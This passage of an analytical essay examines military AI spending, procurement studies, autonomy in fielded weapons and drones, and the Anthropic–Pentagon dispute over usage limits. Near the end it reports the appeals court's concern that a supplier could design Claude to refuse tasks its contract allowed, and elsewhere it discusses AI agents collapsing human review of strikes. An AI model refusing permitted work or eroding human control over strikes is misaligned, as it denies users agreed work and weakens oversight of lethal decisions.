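Buying unmanned systems and making them work together account for $21.4 billion, or 40 per cent of the total. That is 60 per cent more than the $13.4 billion requested a year earlier, though the two amounts don't cover exactly the same things. The Pentagon's comptroller also listed counter-drone technology in a separate $21 billion, so it isn't clear how officials divided counter-drone spending between the two sums.

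Congress had provided very little of this money by late November 2026. The Congressional Research Service reports that the House, the Senate Armed Services Committee and the House Appropriations Committee each supported only the $1 billion in the regular budget. The Senate Armed Services Committee would also limit the group's funds until the Pentagon delivered overdue reports. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a further $3 billion for the group, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. If Congress agreed to both amounts, the group would receive $4 billion, about 7 per cent of the request.

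The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, an approach House appropriators called "risky and uncoordinated". In October, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, was still asking for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation, though it is unclear whether he meant the same money. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that Senator Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel, said Congress was "out of time" to pass such a bill.

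The earlier reconciliation law is a better guide to what the Pentagon can buy, because Congress passed it. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Spend $151 Billion on Ships, Missiles, Fighter Jets* (2026) reports a plan to use about $15 billion of that money to mass-produce low-cost weapons such as drones. No known spending on Maven, the Pentagon's main decision-support software, comes close to that amount, so the Pentagon clearly puts more money into unmanned vehicles than into Maven.

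The US defense budget request for fiscal 2027 doesn't show whether more money would go to AI weapons or to AI for intelligence and planning, because some of the spending could support both. MeriTalk reports that the request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service lists $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal", which may be the same project without construction costs, since its analysis leaves those out. A data centre can be used to train the model in a drone, run searches for intelligence analysts or draft a supply officer's emails. If the whole $46 billion is counted as decision support, that category is far larger than the $21.4 billion for unmanned systems and collaborative autonomy. Without the infrastructure money, the $21.4 billion is about nine times the $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network.

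### Studies that sort the contracts

Researchers can look at what each contract buys, but this may not avoid the problem. The Brookings study covers 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions include "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The Defense Department awarded 1,319 of them, which made up almost 99 per cent of the total potential value.

Denford and colleagues sorted the contracts by standard industry codes, not by military task. Two codes, one for professional, scientific and technical services and the other for information businesses, account for 98 per cent of the spending, although many contracts have no code yet. The method made it likely that almost none of the coded money would go to manufacturers, so this result supports King less strongly than it looks. The sample leaves out a contract for 5,000 drones if the contract's description never mentions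 AI. A company that writes target-recognition software for a munition could have the same code as one that writes a program for analysts. The study is useful for tracking how many contracts officials describe as AI, but it can't show what share of them is for intelligence and targeting support and what share is for autonomous weapons.

Toh and Ayoub sort by military use. They relied on public records and interviews, and they group the Pentagon's main investments into surveillance, analysis and target selection; autonomous capabilities; foundation models, which include language models; and AI infrastructure. They estimate that AI-related program costs for autonomous systems and for surveillance and intelligence analysis could exceed $75 billion. Five large figures in their report happen to add up to that amount, though they may have reached it another way:

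| Item | Amount | Kind of figure | What it mainly buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Dome missile defence | $25 billion | Appropriation | Missile defence |
| Army headsets | Up to $22 billion | Contract ceiling | Information for soldiers |
| Palantir's agreement with the Army | Up to $10 billion | Ceiling over ten years | Data and decision-support software |
| Autonomous aircraft | About $9 billion | Forecast to 2029 | Drones that fly with fighters |
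| Cloud computing | Up to $9 billion | Contract ceiling | Storage and computing |

By this count, the headsets and Palantir's software make up 43 per cent of the money and the autonomous aircraft 12 per cent, almost the reverse of the fiscal 2026 request. Without the headset contract, the software and the aircraft are about equal. Golden Dome is the hardest to classify because its software is meant both to detect missiles and to help stop them. The contracts in this report are not a complete or random sample, so these percentages can't be taken as shares of military AI spending.

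People also tend to drop the qualifications when they repeat such numbers. The Brennan Center's own short guide to military AI says the Pentagon has allocated at least $75 billion to AI-driven programs since 2016, whereas the full report totals what such programs could cost. The guide also presents the $13.4 billion as a request for autonomous weapons, although the report explains that the money also covers remotely operated drones.

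The same researchers' figures for company revenue avoid the problem of contract ceilings. In fiscal 2025, Palantir earned $903 million from defence contracts and Anduril $912 million. Palantir is best known for decision-support software and Anduril for drones and munitions, so these figures don't show that either kind of AI dominates the budget. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because Anduril also sells the Space Force software for combining surveillance data, and both companies are small beside Lockheed Martin, which took in $76 billion. The older contractors' AI work is part of much larger contracts for aircraft, missiles and radars, and outsiders can't easily separate it.

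Some projects belong in both categories. In January 2026 the Autonomous Warfare Group and the Defense Innovation Unit started a $100 million contest for software that directs drone swarms on a commander's orders. One successful team plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into instructions for the drones. A researcher could reasonably classify this system as a language model, a planning tool or part of a weapon.

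### What Chinese purchases show

Chinese procurement data is better evidence of what the Chinese military wants than the strategy documents King read, though it can't settle the question either. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined nearly 350 contracts from 2020 in which the People's Liberation Army and state-owned defence companies bought AI-related equipment. Signed contracts show a firmer commitment than public statements, but the sample covers a single year, before the war in Ukraine changed how armies thought about drones.

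*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), also published by CSET, uses a newer and much larger source, more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. A request for proposals invites companies to bid, so it shows what a buyer wanted, not whether anyone delivered it. Most of these requests had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes.

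The researchers found requests for software to merge intelligence, choose targets, detect American ships and submarines, and forecast political unrest from news and social media. They say the Chinese military values decision support especially because it sees weaknesses in its officer corps and hopes the software can compensate for them. This fits King's account well, and it gives China a reason to want such software that is unrelated to a shortage of analysts.

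But the study can't show that decision support makes up most of China's military AI, because it focused on command, intelligence and targeting. The researchers largely excluded requests for robotics and autonomous vehicles, which they plan to cover separately, and included drones only when a request tied them to a task such as reconnaissance or relaying communications. They also found no requests for major weapons systems, probably because the military published these documents to attract new commercial suppliers. It would be more likely to order a missile or a fighter from an established state company, perhaps in secret.

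The excluded requests matter because, according to The Decoder, the same three researchers have written elsewhere that Chinese procurement requests also cover AI for unmanned combat vehicles. Even within the study, one request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The researchers treat this as command software, though a budget analyst might count it as part of a drone fleet.

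Probasco and colleagues also did not count the requests by task, because many were too vague to classify or combined several tasks, and they judged that a count could mislead. The 9,000 requests are good evidence that China wants AI for intelligence and targeting on a wide scale, but they don't show whether it wants this more than it wants autonomous weapons.

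## Autonomy in weapons already in use

King argues that armed forces use AI for intelligence and targeting support, not for autonomous engagement. The second half of that claim can be tested against weapons in service, but not against procurement records. The US Navy has had guns that automatically select and fire at missiles since 1980, and Ukraine and Russia now use attack drones with onboard AI. How far these examples count against King's claim depends on which decisions are automated in each weapon.

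### Missile defences with an automatic mode

The Phalanx combines a radar and a rapid-fire cannon on one mount. When a ship's crew sets it to automatic, it searches for incoming missiles, selects the most threatening one, opens fire and corrects its aim by tracking its own rounds. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, can fire guided missiles automatically at targets much farther away, and land-based Patriot batteries also have an automatic mode. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. Its operators normally approve launches, but the system can reportedly fire without them.

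Navies wanted automatic modes because missiles leave crews so little time to respond. If a ship's radar first detects a missile 25 kilometres away, skimming the sea at 300 metres a second, the missile will hit in about 83 seconds. If the crew takes a minute to identify it and agree to fire, it will be only seven kilometres away. The ship may also face several missiles at once.

These weapons don't need machine learning. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, explain that autonomous weapons work from target profiles that people program beforehand, and that some writers even count landmines among them. A hypothetical profile for a ship's weapon system might cover any object that is approaching at more than 200 metres a second, is flying below 100 metres, will pass within a kilometre of the ship, and doesn't answer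 the radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft. The system fires at anything that matches the profile unless the crew stops it.

Engineers could write such rules in the 1970s because a radar measures distance, direction and speed as numbers. A camera produces a grid of coloured dots, and nobody has written a rule that can pick out a camouflaged tank from those dots in every kind of light, so engineers had to wait for machine learning to do that. Rules are easier to inspect than a trained model, but they fail when something harmless meets their conditions, and Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

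In *Army of None*, Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons of this kind, so autonomous engagement in this sense is common. King could fairly reply that these systems follow fixed rules, mostly shoot at missiles and aircraft, and work under a crew's supervision. King could defend a claim about AI this way, but not a claim that armed forces keep people in charge of every shot.

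### Harpy and other weapons that search

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, looks for air-defence radars. A radar has to transmit to be useful, and each type has a recognisable frequency and pattern of pulses. Before launch, the crew chooses a search area and loads a list of radar types. Harpy's receiver compares every signal it picks up with that list. When one matches, the munition dives at the source. If the radar switches off during the dive, Harpy can break off and go back to circling.

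Harpy is a fully autonomous weapon because no person sees the radar or approves the attack beforehand. It attacks crewed sites on the ground, and it can't tell whether the radar stands in a field or beside a hospital. Like Phalanx, it matches signals to a list and doesn't use machine learning. Israel has sold it to several countries, including China and India. Newer weapons aren't always more autonomous. For example, Harop, a later relative of Harpy from the same makers, has a camera through which an operator can choose the target or call off the attack.

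Some missiles also search for their targets. Wood and colleagues list the Brimstone anti-tank missile and the LRASM, an American anti-ship missile that can select a particular vessel from a group. People decide where to send each missile and what it may look for, and the missile makes the final selection within those limits.

### How a drone stays on its target

Most of the AI in Ukrainian and Russian attack drones handles only terminal guidance, which soldiers also call "last-mile targeting" or "target lock". A pilot flies the drone by watching its video, but jammers near the front often cut the radio link in the last few hundred metres of the flight.

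When the pilot marks a target, such as a lorry, with a box on the screen, the drone's computer saves the pixels inside the box. In each new video frame, the tracker searches near the lorry's last position for the patch that most closely matches the saved one. If the best match is left of centre, the autopilot steers left. The computer repeats this many times a second using only the drone's own camera, so the drone can keep following the lorry if jamming cuts its link to the pilot. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the technique to the focus tracking that ordinary cameras have had for years.

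A tracker that follows only pixels easily loses its target. When the lorry drives into shade, its pixels change and the best match may be a patch of road. The lorry also grows on the screen as the drone approaches, so the tracker has to keep updating the saved patch, and small errors can gradually move it onto a nearby wall. Newer software also recognises what kind of object it is following, so it holds the lock better and can find the lorry again when it comes out from behind trees, but the pilot still chooses the target.

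VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such attack with a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a company founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt. Scouts had seen signs of a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses near the border village of Borysivka, and jamming had caused two ordinary drones to crash. A pilot with the call sign Lipa flew a Bumblebee over the site while his navigator checked the video against a digital map and confirmed the building. Lipa locked on and flipped a switch to hand over control. The Bumblebee lost contact with them as it neared the ground, but it kept going and exploded against the outer wall. It is unclear whether it hurt anyone.

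The pilot chooses the target, but once the link fails, no one controls the drone or can call off the attack. If a child walks up to the lorry in the last five seconds, a pilot with a working link could steer away, but a drone following a patch of pixels will not.

### How many drones have it and how often they hit

Most published figures come from makers, officials and unnamed sources. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports what a Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024. In March 2025, Breaking Defense reported estimates by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS. Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026) relies on a defence source for its figures on the Hornet. The Hornet has a range of more than 200 kilometres and is made by the same company as the Bumblebee.

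| What is counted | Figure | Who claims it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-guided drones before the planned expansion in 2025 | About 10,000, or 0.5% of purchases | Bondar, in Breaking Defense |
| Share Ukraine wanted among drones bought in 2025 | At least 50% | Bondar's estimate, in Breaking Defense |
| Bumblebee combat flights by spring 2025 | More than 1,000 | The maker, in VTC News |
| Hornets used in about three months to September 2026 | More than 10,000, with AI guidance in most strikes | Unnamed defence source, in Rozouvan |
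| Hit rate of manually flown drones in 2024 | 30–50% | Unnamed official, in GZERO Media |
| Hit rate in one brigade before and after adding AI modules | 20% before, 80% after | Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the modules, in Kyiv Independent |

Nobody seems to have published the share of drones that carried terminal guidance in 2025 or 2026. Trench Art, a newsletter, dates its large-scale use to 2025 for small short-range drones and to 2026 for longer-range ones, which fits the Hornet figure. But when VTC News described the Bumblebee in January 2026, drones that people flew all the way to the target still made up most of the total and caused most of the casualties. Ukraine may therefore have fallen well short of 50 per cent.

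The figures on hit rates are less consistent than they first appear. Bondar estimates, according to Breaking Defense, that AI guidance makes a drone three or four times as likely to hit its target. That is impossible if the manual hit rate is already 50 per cent, and a fourfold gain requires a starting rate of 25 per cent or less. Azhnyuk's 20 per cent meets that condition, but he was describing preliminary results from one brigade, and he sells the modules. The official cited by Reuters was probably describing easier conditions or an earlier stage of the jamming contest.

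Breaking Defense's figures imply that a million such drones would increase total hits by a factor of between 2 and 2.5, since half of two million drones would hit three or four times as often and the other half would hit as before. The figures don't support its conclusion that this would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power".

How much a tracker helps depends on where the jamming starts. In this invented example, every drone with a working link hits, and the tracker holds its lock for nine in ten of the drones that lose the link after the pilot has marked a target:

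| 100 drones | Link lasts to impact | Link lost after lock | Link lost before the pilot finds a target | Hits without tracker | Hits with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming close to the target | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 74 |
| Jamming farther out | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 38 |

The same tracker nearly quadruples hits in one place but slightly less than doubles them in the other. It can't help drones that lose contact before the pilot has seen a target. Those drones would need software that finds a target by itself, so enemy jamming that takes effect farther out gives drone makers a reason to build it.

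### Interceptor drones

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with long-range Shahed drones, and Ukraine increasingly shoots them down with cheaper drones. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (JL, 2026), a repost of a New York Times report, describes a test by the manufacturer SkyFall with a replica Shahed. The software detected the replica before the pilot could and marked it with a green square. The pilot flew closer, ordered the interceptor to follow and let go of the controls. When the interceptor was close enough, the pilot pressed a button to attack.

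SkyFall says its interceptors have made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on such drones since November 2025, out of thousands of interceptions overall, so the AI-assisted share is probably a few per cent at most. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that another company, MaXon, had automated 95 per cent of the interception process. That figure is hard to interpret without a list of the steps. The remaining 5 per cent includes choosing the target and authorising the attack, after which MaXon's system guides itself to the Shahed, identifies it and homes in.

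Interceptors are the weapons most likely to lose the final human approval. SkyFall is already testing a system that launches automatically when radar detects an attack. Shahed drones carry no crew. They move fast and some now dodge, so software can follow them better than a pilot watching delayed video. An automatic interceptor would do much the same job as Phalanx, but a learned model would replace some of the rules. It could still hit a friendly aircraft, but it is less likely to kill a civilian than a drone that hunts people on the ground. SkyFall's engineers are also testing a drone of that kind. In the same exercise, its software located a colleague in the clearing, locked onto him and waited for the pilot's decision.

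### Drones said to choose their own targets

The best-documented case of a drone choosing its own target is a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports the evidence that Ukrainian officials and drone experts gave the New York Times. The drone, a cheap type called Molniya, was flying in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. Molniyas that hit the city had cameras but no antennas to link them to an operator, and investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. The computer in the fatal drone was not encrypted, and experts who read its contents found terrain pictures for navigation and code that they said showed which objects the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

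By their account, an operator sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was meant to pick out an object such as a propane tank. The drone missed, and Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that it hit the wall of a building beside the station.

The missing antennas show that nobody was steering at the end, but Rzeczpospolita points out that a drone on a fixed route wouldn't need an antenna either. The computer isn't decisive, because drones also use that model of computer to navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures. The code is much stronger evidence, but the only experts who have described it work with Ukraine, which has an interest in the finding. The reporters saw the remains of two other drones, not the one that killed three people. Bondar told the New York Times that this would be the first documented case of its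 kind if the findings are confirmed.

Even if every finding is right, the software may not have chosen the target. A Russian operator may have selected that station, leaving the drone to decide only which part of it to hit. If the drone would instead have attacked any propane tank it found in the neighbourhood, the software chose the target. Headlines such as Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) don't distinguish between these possibilities. In either case, nobody could have stopped the drone once it was on its way.

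The strike may not be an isolated case. Three days earlier, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist known as Flash said that Russia had begun using the autonomous Molniya on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia, according to the Ukrainian news site DSnews. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian intelligence and officers have also described two other Russian models, the V2U and the MS001, as able to select targets. Those descriptions are based largely on captured parts, which show what a drone could compute but not whether it selected targets in use.

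A Ukrainian claim, if true, is a clearer case of autonomy because software chose whom to kill, but the evidence is weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that in mid-2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their own radio links, searched for targets and attacked without anyone's approval. The only source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed his account. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*, he told New Scientist that piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and that observers concluded the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". No video has been released, and no second witness has come forward.

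In Libya in 2020, Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones may have attacked retreating fighters without an operator. The UN panel that raised the possibility in 2021 didn't establish that any drone chose its own target or killed anyone, and the manufacturer denied that the drone chooses its own targets.

Ukraine's official descriptions of its long-range drones are harder to classify. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that the defence ministry says the drones identify military equipment from live video in the last phase of flight. This could mean confirming a target that staff chose from satellite pictures, or choosing any suitable vehicle in the area. Descriptions of the Hornet are also unclear. Janes' reference book, which Rozouvan cites, credits it with "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement". But Dmytro Zhluktenko, an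 analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said an operator picks the target over Starlink and the drone's target lock takes over when a steep dive breaks the connection. He added that all systems now in the field largely keep a human in the loop, according to the news agency UNIAN. More than 10,000 Hornets would greatly strengthen the case against King if they chose their own targets, but according to Zhluktenko, operators pick the targets.

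Ukraine has practical reasons to hold back from full autonomy. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software could tell a tank from a person but could not tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, partly because most of its training video came from cheap analogue cameras. Azhnyuk said full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations, but he saw no prospect of using it on a large scale. Both spoke before the 2026 cases. Ukraine has since been testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets, as Fedorov acknowledged after leaving office. Meduza reports no known deaths from those tests.

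### Who chooses, who approves and who can stop it

| Weapon | Who chooses the target? | Who approves the shot? | Can a person stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, Aegis or Patriot in automatic mode | Software, by preset rules | Nobody, shot by shot | Yes, if the crew reacts in time |
| Iron Dome as normally operated | Software, by preset rules | An operator | Yes, before launch |
| Harpy | Software, from a list of radar types | Nobody; the crew approves only the search | Not once it is on its way |
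| Attack drone with target lock | The pilot | The pilot | Only while the link works |
| SkyFall or MaXon interceptor | The operator | The operator | Only while the link works |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, if the findings hold | An operator chose the station; software chose the object | Nobody after launch | No |
| Ukrainian test of 2024, if the account is true | Software | Nobody after launch | No |

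The automatic defences and Harpy have selected their own targets for decades, so "not autonomous engagement" is wrong as a description of military technology in general. It is a much more accurate description of how militaries use machine learning. The two most credible reports of learned software choosing what to attack on the ground involve a handful of drones, and one of them relies on a single witness who has a stake in the matter. Militaries could be using such software more widely in secret.

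The other half of King's contrast has weakened more. Thousands of weapons now use machine learning for terminal guidance, which is part of the engage step, so armed forces no longer confine AI to analysis and planning. His claim now holds only in that a person still usually picks the target, and in Ukraine that person often can't reverse the decision in the last seconds of flight.

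## How target suggestion can turn into autonomous engagement

Decision-support software can become part of an autonomous weapon in small steps. The early steps mostly require better software, while the last ones mostly require someone to give the software more authority. For the missile launcher on the forest road, the steps would look like this:

| What the software does | Technical change needed | Change of authority needed |
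|---|---|---|
| Labels the lorry as a possible launcher | A trained detection model | None, since an analyst accepts or rejects the label |
| Nominates it as a target | Merged sensor data and a rule for which objects qualify | Staff let software add candidates to their list |
| Recommends a weapon | Current data on aircraft, fuel and munitions | None, since a commander still chooses |
| Sends the order once a commander approves | A digital link from headquarters to the weapon or its crew | Staff no longer write and check a separate order |
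| Strikes unless someone objects | A timer and a cancel button | Silence counts as approval |
| Strikes without approval | Enough reliability to work unsupervised | A commander approves a kind of target, an area and a period in advance |

Maven already lets a user order a strike from the same software that ranks the weapons. Programming that software to strike when a timer runs out would be a small job, but it would bring the biggest change in legal status. Directive 3000.09 would presumably class the software and its weapon together as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, because a person could stop the strike but would not have chosen the target.

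Weapons don't have to pass through every step. Harpy's crews approve a search and never an individual radar.

### When silence counts as approval

If strikes go ahead unless someone objects, those that staff have no time to check go ahead too, whereas a rule requiring approval would block them. In a hypothetical example, software nominates 100 targets in an hour, and 20 of them are mistakes. Staff have time to check 40, including eight of the mistakes, and they catch all eight. Without an approval rule, the 60 unchecked strikes go ahead, including 12 on mistaken targets.

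If every strike needs approval, the force makes 32 strikes, all of them correct, and the other 60 nominations wait. With the same software and equally careful staff, it makes 92 strikes if they go ahead unless someone objects, of which 80 are correct and 12 are mistakes. A commander under attack might think 48 more correct strikes are worth 12 mistakes, especially if nobody can tell beforehand which strikes will be mistakes.

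Jamming makes this rule more dangerous. If the weapon is a drone circling over the forest, the operator can cancel a strike only while the radio link works. Once jamming cuts the link, a drone set to strike unless someone objects will strike without approval, because no objection can reach it.

### What pushes armed forces towards automation

Jamming is the strongest pressure toward autonomous engagement in Ukraine. Terminal guidance doesn't help when jamming begins before the pilot has seen a target. The commander can then either lose the drone or approve a broader attack, such as one on any launcher in the forest before noon. A person still approves the attack, but does so earlier and leaves more of the choice of target to the software.

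This is technically possible because developers can shrink a detection model trained for analysts until it runs on a drone's computer. But the drone lacks the other evidence available at headquarters, such as an intercepted radio signal or an analyst's second look. In the earlier example, only 31 per cent of the detector's alerts were launchers, so a munition that attacked every alert would hit other vehicles more than twice as often as launchers.

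Short reviews can also make the reviewer look unnecessary. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates this with a fictional war in which software scores a man called Christo seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army. The system treats anyone who scores seven or more as a member. An analyst has three minutes to check the evidence, which includes posts in a dialect the analyst can't read. The analyst skips part of the evidence and confirms the score, and commanders quickly approve sending a surveillance drone.

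The story is an argument, not evidence of how any army behaves, but it shows how an official could claim that removing the analyst would save three minutes and change nothing else. The same facts would also support giving the analyst an hour and a translator instead.

A military could use records of commanders' approvals to train AI systems and to justify automation. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's computer-vision models, already feeds analysts' observations back into its AI systems to improve later analysis. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the agency's associate director for operations, described this cycle in June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. He was talking about image analysis, but a military could collect commanders' decisions on strikes in the same way.

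A record of how often reviewers agree with the software shows what they accepted, which may differ from what was true. Suppose two units use software that is right 80 per cent of the time. Reviewers in the first unit check carefully and reject all the mistakes and only the mistakes, so they agree with the software 80 per cent of the time. Those in the second click "accept" every time, so their agreement rate is 100 per cent. Human review would look less necessary in the second unit, even though nobody there is checking the suggestions. A better test would put known false targets into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons.

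AI agents could combine several steps, since they carry out a series of tasks without waiting for instructions at each one. Tucker (2026) reports continuing concerns about how much power such agents should have and who governs them in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* describes a future in which agents need people only for the final approval. It asks whether operators have meaningful control when they approve a decision by a network whose reasoning they can't understand.

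If an AI agent found a launcher, nominated it as a target, chose a missile and drafted the order, the commander would approve all four steps with one click. To review them properly, the commander would need to see the evidence behind each step and be able to reject one without restarting the process.

### Intelligence reports without an analyst

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency planned to remove people from an earlier part of the chain. Its previous director said that from June 2026 it would send commanders intelligence produced entirely by machines. The agency doesn't seem to have announced whether this began on schedule.

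Statements by the agency's officials that summer suggest that people still did much of the work. Baker described an analyst who interprets images that computer vision has already sorted. Novelly (2026) reports in *Want to join NGA?* that the agency was looking for recruits with AI skills and retraining its existing workers. Neither account shows that the plan failed, because the agency could produce some routine reports automatically while analysts wrote the rest.

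An agency official said that 85 to 90 per cent of the contracts awarded so far under Luno, the agency's programme for unclassified commercial analysis, used some form of AI, according to Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA's Commercial Chief Says*. That figure includes any use of AI, so it doesn't show how many reports reach a customer without a person having read them.

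A commander still decides what to do with a machine-written report, so the report isn't an autonomous weapon. But it could weaken that decision if no analyst has looked at the image behind it. If software labels an image as showing a launcher that has left its shelter, the commander may be the first person to question the label, with less time and less training in reading images than an analyst would have had.

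### Barriers to automatic strikes

Legal responsibility gives officers a reason to keep approving each strike themselves. The law of war requires people to judge whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. If software hit a timber lorry because nobody pressed "cancel" in time, investigators would have to decide whether to blame the officer at the screen, the commander who set the rule or the developers. Officers have less reason to approve each strike when a commander has approved a type of target and an area in advance, because investigators can then examine that decision.

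Commanders also have practical reasons to want control. A strike can use up a scarce missile, reveal where the attacker is hiding, or destroy a headquarters that was more useful intact because its radio traffic could be intercepted. A detection model doesn't take these consequences into account unless someone has designed it to. Israeli personnel in the experiments that Schneier cites tended to distrust such software, so some officers may resist giving it more authority.

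Testing is difficult even when everyone cooperates. Suppose the Pentagon wanted to be 95 per cent confident that a weapon attacks the wrong object less than once in 1,000 engagements. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of completing *n* independent tests without a mistake would be

0.999^*n*

which falls to 5 per cent at about 3,000 tests. The weapon would therefore have to pass about 3,000 tests without a single mistake. Three thousand pictures of the same lorry in the same desert would not count as independent tests, and no number of tests in a desert would show how the weapon performs in snow or against a new decoy.

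American rules are a weaker barrier to autonomous engagement than they may appear. Directive 3000.09 is a Pentagon policy, so the department can revise it or waive its senior review without a vote in Congress. A statute would be harder to change, and the proposed AI Guardrails Act would put limits on military AI into law. A law that required a person to approve each strike would rule out strikes without approval, including those that go ahead unless someone objects. It would still permit a 20-second approval unless it also specified what the person had to check.

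### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can try to set their own limits, as Anthropic did for its model Claude. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's policy for military users had always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't directly see how the military used Claude and couldn't enforce the limits by technical means.

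In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 required every Pentagon contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use", under a heading in which he rejected "Utopian Idealism" in favor of "Hard-Nosed Realism".

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he said, the Pentagon would either name it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

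Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which he formally issued on 3 March. The Pentagon relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. It also said that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

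The Pentagon argued that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. Thayer (2026) makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argues that when the military depends on a product, a supplier that reserves control over its lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations. The concern is reasonable if a commander might discover during a war that a model refuses a task. But it is a better reason to choose another supplier than to ban contractors from using Claude.

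The Pentagon also denied wanting what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department did not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. But under Directive 3000.09, a weapon can be autonomous even when people are involved in its use. A commander who sends a munition to search a forest for any launcher is involved, although the munition selects which launcher to strike.

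The two courts reached different results:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction |
| 8 April | Washington appeals court | Refused to suspend the designation during the case |
| 27 August | California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | Washington appeals court | Upheld the designation, by two votes to one |

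In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than similar AI models. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, which Lin thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

The judges in Washington applied a different law. The majority said that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the military version after delivery, but the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send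 updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk under the law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The distinction matters because the Pentagon can plan around an openly stated limit or buy something else, whereas sabotage depends on the Pentagon not knowing about it.

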